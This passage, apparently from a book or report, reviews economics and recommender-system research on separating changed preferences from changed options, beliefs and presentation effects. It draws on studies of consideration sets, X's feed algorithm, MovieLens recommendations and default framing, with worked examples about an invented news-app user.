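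One experiment tested what happens when some combinations of scores are rare. Each answer in the data had one score for truthfulness and another for following instructions. A rule written for the experiment decided which answer won, with a weight of three quarters on following instructions and one quarter on truthfulness. A model then had to learn to predict the winners without seeing the scores or the rule.

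| Correlation between the two qualities in training | Accuracy when they were related in the same way in the test | Accuracy when they were negatively related in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset, which is widely used, was 0.63. A developer who tested only on new answers of the usual kind would see almost no problem, as the middle column shows. The errors appear when the assistant starts writing answers of a different kind.

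The difficulty increases when people write their own questions. Medical experts, for example, ask more technical questions, receive answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other people do. In a second experiment, one simulated group judged answers by helpfulness and another by harmlessness. When each group had judged only its own type of question, all three of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models predicted its choices on the other group's questions with accuracy just below 55%, little better than chance. Accuracy improved as the groups' questions overlapped more.

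Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend randomly assigning questions and answers to people and deliberately varying qualities that usually go together. To measure preference change, a developer could write a fixed set of answers in which length and completeness vary separately, and show them to new and long-standing users. Comparing users' choices in January and December would not be enough if the assistant had started writing longer answers in between.

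### Options that people overlook

A log can record everything on the screen without recording what a person considered. Someone who always picks politics may have considered and rejected the sports stories, or may never have looked at them. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how to estimate which options a person considered from choices alone, provided that an attribute of each option, such as its price, varies.

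Suppose a person's insurance plan renews by default and has one rival. If the person weighs both plans, only the difference in price should matter, so raising the current plan's price by $100 should make them exactly as likely to switch as cutting the rival's price by $100. More generally, the current plan's price should affect demand for the rival as much as the rival's price affects demand for the current plan, a property economists call symmetry.

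Suppose a person looks at a rival plan only when their current plan gets too expensive. They will miss a price cut by the rival but notice a price increase on their own plan, so their switching responds more to the current plan's price than to the rival's. The size of this difference shows how much the current plan's price affected their attention.

Call the chance that the person considers both plans μ, and let s be the chance that they pick the rival when they do consider both. Then:

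chance of choosing the rival = μs

chance of staying = (1 − μ) + μ(1 − s)

When the current plan's price goes up, the rival gains customers for two reasons. People who were already considering both plans find the rival more attractive, and some people start to consider it for the first time. When the rival's price goes up, the current plan gains customers only for the first reason. By symmetry, the first effect is equally large in both cases, so subtracting one gain from the other leaves only the effect on attention:

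proportional change in μ = (gain to the rival when the current plan's price rises − gain to the current plan when the rival's price rises) ÷ rival's share

Suppose the rival has 20% of customers. A $10 increase in the current plan's price raises the rival's share by 3 percentage points, and a $10 increase in the rival's price raises the current plan's share by 1 point. The difference is 2 points, a tenth of the rival's share, so the $10 increase in the current plan's price raised μ, the share of people who consider the rival, by about a tenth. The analyst repeats this at successively higher prices for the current plan until the imbalance disappears, on the assumption that by then everyone is considering both plans. Adding up the proportional changes gives the total change in the logarithm of μ. If the total is 0.5, then μ was e^(−0.5), or about 61%, at the original price. Since the rival's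 share was 20%, about a third of the people who considered it chose it.

With more options, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl let each option's chance of being noticed depend on its own price. Every pair of options then gives an equation. With enough options there are more equations than unknowns, so the analyst can also check whether the model fits.

They tested the method on 149 students at Yale, who made 50 choices each among products from the university bookstore. Each choice offered a random selection from ten products at random prices, and the experimenters made expensive products more likely to appear. At the end, each student received one of the products they had picked and paid for it out of $25 they had been given. The experimenters then analysed the 7,450 choices as if they did not know which products had been on the screen.

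An ordinary logit model, which assumed that the students had considered all ten products every time, estimated the effect of price at −0.054. With the true menus, the estimate was −0.173. The ordinary model underestimated how much price deterred students because they often bought expensive products, which had been on the screen more often. The new method gave −0.196 or −0.157, depending on how the researchers fitted it. It also estimated the effect of price on whether a product appeared as 0.137 or 0.133, when the true value was 0.15.

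The ordinary model also treated products that rarely appeared as if students disliked them. It scored one of them at −1.41 against a reference product, although students who could see it valued it slightly more than the reference, at 0.37. The new method's estimates, 1.47 and 0.61, had the right sign but were imprecise. An analyst could make the same mistake about the readers of a news app that rarely shows sport.

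The experiment favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers chose which products appeared using the same type of rule that the method assumes. They also treated participants as having considered everything on the screen. Real attention may follow a different rule.

An earlier version of the paper (Abaluck and Adams, 2017) applied the approach to older Americans' choices of prescription drug insurance. Most people keep the same plan from year to year. A conventional model attributed this to a switching cost of $1,000 to $1,400 per person. Allowing for people who did not look at other plans reduced the estimate to between $0 and $300. Repeated choices can therefore be weak evidence that people strongly prefer what they chose.

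The method works only if prices, or something else that people care about equally for every option, vary for reasons unrelated to people's tastes. That variation must also affect which options people notice. If a reader never scrolls past the third story, whatever the stories are, the choices can remain symmetrical and the method will not detect the inattention. The method also assumes that the unmeasured reasons for noticing an option are unrelated to the unmeasured reasons for liking it.

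Personalised systems rarely supply such variation by themselves. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, as Zielnicki and colleagues point out, so there are no prices to compare. The system does vary how prominently it shows each item, but it bases this on its predictions of what the user will like. Users are therefore more likely to notice items they already prefer, which violates the method's assumption.

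A company can create the variation by randomising. The travel site Expedia randomised the order of hotels in its search results, and Abaluck and Adams found in the data that the order affected which hotels people noticed but not how much they valued them. They fitted their model to hotels in the third to tenth positions, and it predicted which ones would gain most from moving to the top two. A news app that randomises its stories could use the same approach to estimate which stories its readers overlook.

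### Accounts that people follow

Social media users partly determine their own options by choosing which accounts to follow, so a system that influences those choices can affect what they see long after it stops making recommendations. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that shows how this can happen. At the time, X users could choose either a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed or an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow.

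The experiment paid active US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it and of switching it off for people who had.

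Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Their opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Their party allegiance and feelings towards the other party did not detectably change.

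Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The index shifted by 0.02 standard deviations. This part of the experiment had about three times as many people as the other, so a small sample does not explain the result.

The accounts that people followed showed the same pattern. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially political activists, while those who switched away from it kept following much the same accounts as before. Gauthier and colleagues also looked at what people who had switched the algorithm on would see in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This estimate comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension to record their feeds.

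The list of accounts a person follows records their past choices and affects which posts they see later. A person may follow an activist because the algorithm showed them the activist's posts. They then keep seeing the activist's posts every day, even after switching to the chronological feed. Their opinions and reading could stay the same for months because their options have stayed the same, without any lasting change in what they would choose from different options.

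Different options cannot explain the differences in opinion, because everyone answered the same survey questions. But people's views on a criminal investigation depend on what they have recently read about it, so the algorithm may have changed their beliefs without changing their preferences.

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off could also have had different effects because the two groups of users differed. Those who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and were on average older and better educated. The effects still differed after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

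The X results could also explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. That experiment measured only the effect of switching the algorithm off. If the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, the chronological feed would still have shown them posts from those accounts, and a null result would be weak evidence about the effect of having used the algorithm. The two experiments also differed in platform, year and the owners' aims, so the effects themselves may have been different.

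Leaving a platform removes both the algorithm and the accounts a person follows, and it does seem to affect political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating people's Facebook accounts reduced political polarization. This result fits their explanation, although leaving Facebook also changes much else about how people spend their time.

A probe menu could help separate the algorithm's lasting effect on people from its lasting effect on their feeds. After the seven weeks, researchers could offer every participant the same list of unfamiliar accounts, chosen without regard to the algorithm, and ask which they would like to follow. If those who had used the algorithm picked more conservative accounts, the lasting effect could not be fully explained by the accounts they already followed limiting what they were offered. The invented news app needs the same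 precaution. If its user has spent the year following politics reporters, the stories on the probe menu must be chosen without regard to those follows.

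## Separating changed preferences from changed beliefs

The hypothetical user picked politics 50% of the time on January's probe menus and 62% of the time on December's. Different options cannot explain this increase. The user may care more about politics than before, or may only expect politics stories to be better.

Suppose every story turns out to be either rewarding or a waste of time, and a waste of time is worth nothing. Before reading, a story is then worth the chance that it will be rewarding multiplied by the value of a rewarding story. In January this was 0.5 × 4 = 2 for both politics and sport, so the user picked each half the time. To reach 62%, politics has to be worth about 0.5 more than sport. If layout plays no part and sport stays at 2, either of these changes is enough:

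| What changed by December | Chance of a rewarding politics story, in the user's view | Value of a rewarding politics story | Expected worth | Politics share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's belief | 0.625 | 4 | 2.5 | 62% |
| The user's preference | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 62% |

The choice model uses only the product of the two numbers, so both rows predict the same choices on every menu of such stories. Any other pair with a product of 2.5 fits equally well. For example, a chance of 0.8 and a value of 3.125 describe a user who cares less about politics than in January but has come to trust the app's political coverage. More probe menus would not separate these cases, but information about the stories could. If the user learned that exactly half of politics stories are rewarding, the user in the first row would go back to 50% and the user in the second would stay at 62%.

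Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists face this problem whenever people choose without knowing what will follow. One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people value fairness. Manski compares a selfish proposer, who wants only their own payoff, with a fair-minded one, who cares equally about both payoffs. With $12 to divide, their best offers are:

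| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer's offer | Fair-minded proposer's offer |
|---|---|---|
| It rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $3 | $6 |
| It rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $6 | $6 |
| It rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of everything | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish.

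Economists usually separate preferences from beliefs by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible, because ordinary people would have to solve the same statistical problems that economists disagree about. A wrong assumption about expectations can also reverse a conclusion about preferences. Suppose that students ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them. A researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they do not care about earnings. Manski recommends asking people for their expectations, as probabilities, and combining the answers with their choices. A news app could ask users to estimate the probability that they will be glad they read a story.

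### An experiment on film recommendations

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tested whether recommendations change what people expect of a film before they watch it. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021 on MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but does not show them. The main analysis covers 1,006 users.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one each to the recommended, exposure-only and control groups, so the groups should have appealed to the user equally. Recommended films could appear among the eight "top picks" on the homepage. Exposure-only films could appear in a survey but not among the top picks. The survey showed a film's title and poster, and asked what rating the user expected to give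 it and how sure they were. It also covered recommended films, before and after the site recommended them. Control films appeared in neither the survey nor the top picks.

A survey question makes someone notice a film without suggesting that it is good. The difference between the recommended and exposure-only groups should therefore measure the effect of a recommendation beyond making people consider the film.

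Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added another 1.8, for a total of about 3.2%. (The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as a gain over the control group, but its regression table puts them on top of exposure.)

The split between the effects of exposure and recommendation depends on how the researchers counted viewing. The figures above count a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a date for watching it. When Aridor and colleagues counted every new rating instead, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation 1.3. That count can include films users saw years ago and rated only because the survey asked about them, so it may exaggerate the effect of exposure.

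In the exposure-only group, users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star in their expected rating. They were also 2 to 3 points more likely to watch it when they were completely sure of that rating than when they were completely unsure.

Recommendations also led people to look for information. They raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while exposure had no such effect. Users who opened the page became surer of their expectations, which also moved 0.19 stars closer to the site's predicted rating. But these users chose to open the page, so some of the change may reflect an interest they already had.

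On average, recommendations had no detectable effect on beliefs. They changed beliefs only about films the user had been unsure of. Even for the films users were least sure of, expected ratings moved only about a twentieth of a star closer to the site's prediction, and uncertainty fell by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying these changes by the strength of the links between beliefs and viewing gives an increase in viewing of about 0.1 percentage points, far short of 1.8.

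### Why the unexplained part is not a preference change

The other 1.7 points may not have come from changed preferences, because the survey could measure beliefs after a recommendation only for films that the user had still not watched. Suppose a site recommends 100 films, and as a result the user comes to believe that two of them are excellent but doesn't change their opinion of the other 98. The user watches the two, so the next survey covers only the other 98 and shows no change in beliefs, even though the recommendations worked entirely through beliefs. Aridor and colleagues recognise this problem and describe their test as conservative.

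The survey also asked for only two numbers, so it could have missed other ways that recommendations affect choices. Recommendations might convince someone that a film is right for tonight, or remind them of it several times in a week, without changing the rating they expect to give it.

The design also makes a general change in taste an unlikely explanation. Each user had films in all three groups. If the recommendations had made a user fonder of thrillers, the user would have watched more thrillers from the control group too, and the change would have largely cancelled out in the comparison. To detect such a change, an experimenter would have to give different recommendations to different people.

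In a later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that recommendations influence viewing more by informing people than by getting them to consider a film, especially among less experienced users. This fits the earlier finding that beliefs changed only where users were unsure.

Changed beliefs, like changed preferences, can extend to similar items and last. Users in the experiment were more certain about films that resembled ones they had already watched. Similarly, a reader who enjoys one election story may expect to enjoy the next one more, and so choose politics more often for months. An analyst therefore cannot conclude that preferences changed just because a change in choices covers a whole category or persists.

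Few people will report their beliefs when a site simply asks. After the experiment, the same team added a row of eight films to the MovieLens homepage and asked all users what they expected of each one. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) reports 28,457 answers to about 3 million requests. Of the 22,381 users who saw the requests, 19,182 never answered. A film's popularity made almost no difference to whether people answered, so the missing answers mainly affect which users the data represent. On a news app, the people who answer might be those who already follow the news closely.

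### Loyalty, learning and search

Marketing researchers have a similar problem with repeat purchases. A household that buys a brand once is more likely to buy it again, even after researchers allow for differences in taste between households. *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) uses records of margarine and refrigerated orange juice purchases to test three explanations for this, each of which predicts a different pattern.

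| Explanation | What the last purchase changed | When its effect should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The shopper likes the brand more for having bought it | Neither with experience nor when a rival is on display |
| Learning | The shopper knows better how good the brand is | As the shopper gains experience and has less left to learn |
| Search | The shopper can buy the brand again without looking at the others | When a shop display makes a rival hard to miss |

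The purchases were consistent with loyalty, in which buying a brand changes the shopper's preference for it, but not with learning or search. However, most shoppers already know what margarine and orange juice taste like. News stories are new every day, so learning could explain more of a reader's repeated choices.

The same predictions apply to a reader who keeps picking politics. If the reader is learning, each additional politics story should affect the next choice less than the one before. If the reader is avoiding the effort of search, the effect should nearly disappear on a probe menu with two stories in plain view. An effect that doesn't shrink with repetition and persists on the probe menu is better evidence of a changed preference, although a habit of tapping the same part of the screen could also produce it.

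### Estimating preferences when people are partly informed

An analyst can sometimes correct for people's missing information without asking them what they believe, but economists rarely try. *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models* (Abaluck and Compiani, 2020) counted 350 articles in five leading economics journals since 2015 that estimated discrete choice models, and 315 of them assumed that people were fully informed.

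Abaluck and Compiani tested their method on people choosing among three books. People could see each book's price, title, author, genre and star rating, but had to pay a cost to uncover its discount. An ordinary logit model underestimates how much people care about discounts, because people do not respond to a discount they have not seen.

The method starts with the book that has the largest discount. It assumes that anyone who uncovers this discount also uncovers the discount on every book that at first looked better to them than this one. These people must end up with the book that is best for them overall, because any book that is better for them than the one with the largest discount must have looked better at first, so they would have checked it. They are also the only people who respond when the largest discount changes, so the analyst can use that response to isolate the choices of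 people who act as if they were fully informed.

Let s₁ be the share of people who choose the book with the largest discount, and z₁ the size of that discount. Let zⱼ be the discount on a rival book and xⱼ a visible feature of the rival, such as its star rating. Then:

weight on the hidden feature ÷ weight on the visible feature = (∂²s₁ ÷ ∂z₁∂zⱼ) ÷ (∂²s₁ ÷ ∂z₁∂xⱼ)

The first term on the right measures how much the response to the largest discount changes when the rival's discount changes, and the second measures how much that response changes when the rival's visible feature changes. If changing the rival's discount by a dollar affects the response twice as much as changing its rating by a star, people care twice as much about the dollar as about the star.

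The same people also chose among books with every discount visible, so Abaluck and Compiani could check their estimates against those choices. The ordinary model underestimated the effect of discounts, as expected, and the new method recovered the preferences people showed when fully informed. The experiment did not force people to search in the way the method assumes.

On a news app, users would see the headline but would have to open a preview to learn the quality of the reporting, which the analyst would need to measure separately. The basic method also fails if people open previews because of where they appear on the screen, though Abaluck and Compiani extend it to allow for position. And it assumes that people who look at an option learn the truth about it, which may not hold if the previews are misleading.

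Reynaert, Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes*, instead estimate what people know. They list every piece of information that people might use to predict something, work out the best prediction from each combination, and estimate what share of people use each combination. Among car buyers, they could reject the hypothesis that some had full information about fuel costs. Most buyers predicted fuel costs from either the car's fuel efficiency or its fuel type, and rarely from both. An earlier model that assumed perfect information had substantially overestimated how much buyers cared about fuel costs. In the book experiment, the same kind of assumption led to an underestimate, so an analyst cannot correct the error by always adjusting estimates in the same direction.

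The car-buyer method is also demanding, because the analyst has to list everything that people might know. It works only if people make the best prediction they can from what they know. If a news app has left its readers with false expectations, the analyst may mistake their error for a preference.

Both methods estimate preferences over one period. To measure a change, the analyst would have to apply them in January and again in December, and their assumptions would have to hold both times.

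### Giving everyone the same information

An experimenter can avoid many of these assumptions by supplying the information directly. For the news app, the test needs people who have used the app and comparable people who have not:

1. Offer both groups the same probe menus, and ask how likely each person thinks it is that they will be glad they read each story.
2. On a random half of the menus, add the same information for both groups, such as a neutral summary, the length of the story, and how reliable the outlet's past reporting has been.
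3. Ask for everyone's expectations again on those menus before they choose.
4. Compare choices with and without the information in each group.

Suppose the information lowers the invented user's politics choices from 62% to 57% but does not change the choices of people who have not used the app. The user's log-odds fall from about 0.5 to 0.3. The options then account for 0.5 of the year's original rise of 1.0, and the user's expectations account for at least 0.2. The remaining 0.3 may be a preference change, but it could still include an effect of the layout.

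The second group matters because the information could make politics stories look duller to everyone. If the log-odds also fell by 0.2 for people who had not used the app, the analyst could not infer anything from the drop about what the user had learned from the app.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 62% to 57%, the analyst would need about 1,500 choices with the information and 1,500 without it, so this test also requires pooling data from many users.

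People given the same information may still believe different things. A regular reader may trust their own experience of the app over a summary, while a newcomer relies on the summary. The second set of questions can show whether this has happened. If the two groups still expect different things from politics stories, the 57% still reflects a difference in beliefs. If their expectations now match, the remaining difference in choices needs another explanation.

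Accurate information can also reveal a preference change that mistaken beliefs had hidden. A user might come to care much more about politics but still pick few politics stories if the app's previews make them look worse than they are. The user might start picking more of them only after seeing fair summaries.

### Discovering one's own taste

Readers can learn from a summary what a story contains, but not whether they will enjoy it. Suppose the invented user had read little about politics before the app suggested it, then tried a few stories in the spring and found them fascinating. The user might have acquired a new taste or discovered one they already had.

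*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models the second possibility. Each person has fixed tastes but does not know what they are. After every experience, the person notices how much they enjoyed it and revises their estimate of their tastes to fit all their experiences so far, using least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. A provider decides which things the person experiences together, and so can influence how quickly the person learns.

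People learn their tastes fastest when they try one thing at a time, because they then know what caused their enjoyment. Suppose a reader overestimates their taste for politics and underestimates their taste for sport by the same amount. If a news app always serves a digest with one story of each kind, the two errors cancel, and the reader enjoys the digest about as much as they expected. They therefore have no reason to revise either estimate. Separate stories would correct both errors, because the reader would enjoy politics less than expected and sport more.

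A provider has to know a person's errors to stop their learning in this way. Della Lena and colleagues prove that a provider without that knowledge can still slow learning by repeating the combinations that already dominate the person's history. Breaking up those combinations speeds learning. A recommender that favours popular items could therefore keep people mistaken about their own tastes, even if nobody designed it to.

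True tastes are fixed by assumption in this model, so every change in behaviour counts as a change in belief. Della Lena and colleagues point out that the model can reproduce the shifting and inconsistent choices that Slovic and others attribute to people constructing their preferences. The same behaviour can therefore count as a new preference in one theory and a discovery in another.

An experimenter could ask people who have not used the app to read the politics stories that the invented user read in the spring, and then offer them probe menus. If they choose politics as often as comparable app users do, the app may only have helped its users discover a taste they would have found anyway by reading the same stories. But reading the stories could also have created the taste in both groups, as Ariely and Norton's work on self-herding suggests. Ratings of the first few stories would help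 a little. A reader who loved politics from the first story probably discovered a taste, while one whose enjoyment of similar stories grew over months may have acquired it. Enjoyment could also grow because the reader learned enough about politics to follow the stories.

No experiment can settle this completely, because part of the disagreement is about definitions. Manski notes that economists who study choice under uncertainty usually mean preferences over outcomes, while decision theorists often mean preferences over actions. Picking a politics story is an action, and being well informed or entertained afterwards is an outcome. When a reader learns that politics stories are entertaining, their preferences over actions change but their preferences over outcomes stay the same.

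For the invented user, the choice of definition changes the answer considerably. With layout effects set aside, the possible results are:

| What the analyst means by a preference for politics | Size of the preference change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| How often the user picks politics from a standard menu | 0.5 |
| How often the user picks politics from that menu when everyone has the same information | 0.3 |
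| How often the user would pick politics if everyone also had the same reading experience | Unknown without a trial, and possibly zero |

After seeing the data, a company could choose the last definition to make its influence look small, and a critic could choose the first. The analyst should therefore define the line between belief and preference before collecting any data. Under one workable rule, an expectation is a belief if someone else could check it, such as whether a story is accurate or covers the election. The weight a reader gives to those qualities is a preference. What readers learn about their own enjoyment fits neither category well, so the analyst should estimate it separately where possible and state in advance which total will include it.

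## Separating changed preferences from the effects of presentation

When the invented user sees the same options and information as everyone else, they still choose politics 57% of the time, up from 50% in January, a rise of about 0.3 in log-odds. But the probe menus kept the app's ordinary layout, which by December showed politics stories first and with larger pictures, so some of the rise could come from the layout.

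Every screen has a frame, so an analyst cannot remove it. Some story has to come first, and a form has to either set a default or require an answer. If people choose differently under two frames, the analyst needs a way to use both sets of choices to work out what they want.

### What two frames reveal together

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, offer a method for choices between two options. They illustrate it with an internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Suppose 40% of customers agree when they have to opt in, and 65% agree when the company uses their data unless they opt out. Each customer sees only one of the two policies.

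Let D be 0 under opt-in and 1 under opt-out. For each customer, Y(0) and Y(1) are the choices that customer would make under the two policies, where 1 means sharing the data and 0 means refusing. Y* is the option the customer prefers. A customer is consistent if Y(0) = Y(1). The method rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | Y* does not depend on D | The policy does not change whether a customer wants to share |
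| Frame exogeneity | (Y(0), Y(1)) is independent of D | The customers under each policy are alike, as they would be if the company assigned policies at random |
| Consistency principle | If Y(0) = Y(1), both equal Y* | A customer who would make the same choice under both policies prefers that choice |
| Frame monotonicity | Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for everyone | Nobody shares under opt-in but refuses under opt-out |

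Monotonicity leaves three kinds of customer: those who always share, those who always refuse, and those who follow the default. Under opt-in, only the customers who always share will agree, so they make up 40% of the total. Under opt-out, only those who always refuse will say no, so they make up 35%. Because the customers under each policy are alike, the analyst can add the two figures. The result is that 75% of customers are consistent, and 40 ÷ 75, or 53%, of these prefer sharing. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares who agree under opt-in and opt-out:

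share of consistent people who prefer the option = p₀ ÷ (p₀ + 1 − p₁)

The other 25% follow the default, so their choices don't show what they want. The true share of all customers who prefer sharing is therefore between 40%, if everyone in this group prefers privacy, and 65%, if everyone in it prefers sharing.

People may follow a default because they care less or know less about the choice, so it would be risky to assume that 53% of the default-followers also prefer sharing. Goldin and Reck suggest changing something that affects how readily people follow the default but not what they want, such as time pressure or the complexity of the form. Suppose a simpler form brings agreement to 45% under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Then 95% of customers are consistent, including 20% who weren't before. A quarter of these newly consistent customers, or 5% of all customers, prefer sharing. The possible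 share of all customers who prefer sharing narrows to between 45% and 50%.

### When a frame pushes people both ways

Some customers might distrust a company that presumes their consent, and refuse only when sharing is the default. They would break the monotonicity assumption, and the analyst would mistake them for consistent customers.

Suppose 35% of customers do the opposite of the default, 60% follow it, 5% always share and nobody always refuses. Agreement is still 40% under opt-in and 65% under opt-out, but only 5% of customers now reveal a preference. The true share who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Without monotonicity, the lower limit on this share is p₀ + p₁ − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the upper limit is p₀ + p₁, or 100% if that is smaller. Most people could even prefer one option while most choose the other under both frames.

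Goldin and Reck applied the method to a pension plan at a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to opt in. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, with contributions of 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% under the first policy and 85.9% under the second. With all four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what the analyst assumes about everyone else:

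| Assumption about the inconsistent employees | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None, and some may do the opposite of the default | 35.0% to 100% |
| They all follow the default | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They follow the default and are no keener to enrol than consistent employees | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They follow the default and want the same as consistent employees of the same pay band, age group, sex and race | 75.0% |
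| They follow the default because too little is at stake for them to make an active choice | 69.2% |

Automatic enrolment raised participation in every group that Goldin and Reck could distinguish by pay, age, sex and race. This is consistent with monotonicity but does not prove it, since automatic enrolment could still have made a few people in each group less likely to participate. Employees might also have taken the default as advice from their employer, in which case the default changed their beliefs. Goldin and Reck doubt this, because employees hired under the old policy did not move their contributions towards the new default rate.

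The consistency principle would fail if people made the same mistake under both policies. Young, low-paid employees were the least keen to enrol, perhaps because they gave too much weight to having money now. But the less keen groups were also more likely to leave within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions, so refusing may have been sensible for many of them.

### Counting only choices that agree

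Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a more cautious approach. They conclude that one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. They leave the question open if the person's choices conflict, and they do not try to infer a preference behind the choices.

Under this rule, sharing is better for a customer who agrees under both policies, and neither option is better for a customer who follows the default. To apply it, the company would have to know what each customer does under both policies. Goldin and Reck need only one choice from each customer, but they have to assume monotonicity, and they learn what share of customers is consistent but not which ones. They also assume that someone who follows the default still prefers one of the options, so they can put limits on the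 share of all customers who prefer each option.

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a reader's preference would count as changed if the reader always picked sport in January and always picked politics in December, whatever the layout. The invented user's change would not count, because that user picks some of each in both months. The rule also settles fewer comparisons as the number of frames grows, since each new frame is another chance for the choices to conflict. For an app that tries hundreds of layouts, it would settle few.

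To limit this problem, Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices made by people who misunderstood their options. They point out that American visitors to Britain often step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car. Evidence for excluding a choice can include a test of what the person knew, their admission of a mistake, or findings from neuroscience. On a news app, an analyst could exclude taps on a story that jumped into place just as the reader touched the screen.

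### Layouts that adapt to the reader

The pension default was the same for everyone hired under a given policy. An app that personalises its layout can violate three of Goldin and Reck's assumptions.

The first is exogeneity. Suppose half of an app's readers pick politics 90% of the time wherever it appears, and the other half pick it 10% of the time. The app puts politics first only for the first half. The layout affects nobody's choices, but an analyst who put 10% and 90% into the formula would conclude that only 20% of choices were consistent.

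Randomising the layout solves this problem. If that is impossible, Goldin and Reck describe other ways to estimate what people would choose under each frame in an appendix. The analyst can compare readers who saw different layouts but are alike on everything the app used to choose the layout. If the app puts politics first for everyone whose predicted interest exceeds a cutoff, the analyst can instead compare readers just above and just below the cutoff, though the result applies only to readers near it.

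Personalisation can also violate monotonicity. A personalised layout moves politics up for some readers and sport up for others, so comparing it with a neutral layout combines effects in opposite directions. The analyst should instead compare a politics-first layout with a sport-first one. Even then, monotonicity could fail if a label such as "because you read about the election" attracts one reader and puts off another.

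Separability is the hardest assumption to defend, because a layout can change what people want if they use it for long enough. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a browser extension reordered posts in X's algorithmic feed, moving those that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility between parties up or down. The reordering affected how people felt about the opposing party, not just what they clicked next, though it may have done so by determining which posts they reached before they stopped scrolling. If a layout changes preferences, Y* differs between the two groups, and the method no longer has a single set of preferences to estimate.

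Goldin and Reck's method is best suited to short randomised tests. To find out whether months of exposure have a lasting effect, an experimenter has to remove the frame and measure again.

### Taking the frame away

Suppose an app randomly assigns its readers to three groups for three months and then offers them all the same probe menus in two frames. Frame A puts sport first and frame B puts politics first.

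- The first group uses frame A throughout and picks politics 40% of the time.
- The second group uses frame B throughout and picks politics 65% of the time.
- The third group uses frame B for three months but sees the probe menus in frame A, and picks politics 50% of the time.

The first and third groups see the same layout during the test, so the 10-point difference between them comes from earlier exposure to frame B. The second and third groups had the same earlier exposure, so the 15-point difference between them comes from the layout they see during the test. Of the 25-point total effect, 10 points persist and 15 are momentary. With one choice per reader, the experiment would need about 390 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference.

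The split can depend on which frame the experimenter uses for the test. A fourth group could use frame A for three months and then see the probe menus in frame B. If it picked politics 58% of the time, the lasting effect of exposure would be 7 points when measured in frame B and 10 points when measured in frame A.

*The Effects of Nudges* (Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse, 2021) reports three experiments with a similar but simpler design. A random half of the participants saw a preselected option on the first day, and nobody did on the second. In the first two experiments, the option was a questionnaire that took five minutes longer for no extra pay. In the third, it was a healthier product in an imaginary online supermarket.

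| Experiment | Participants | First day, with and without the default | Second day, same groups, no default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 1,077 | 57.2% and 50.9% | 51.4% and 45.6% |
| Questionnaire, repeated | 1,036 | 64.3% and 55.5% | 62.5% and 53.2% |
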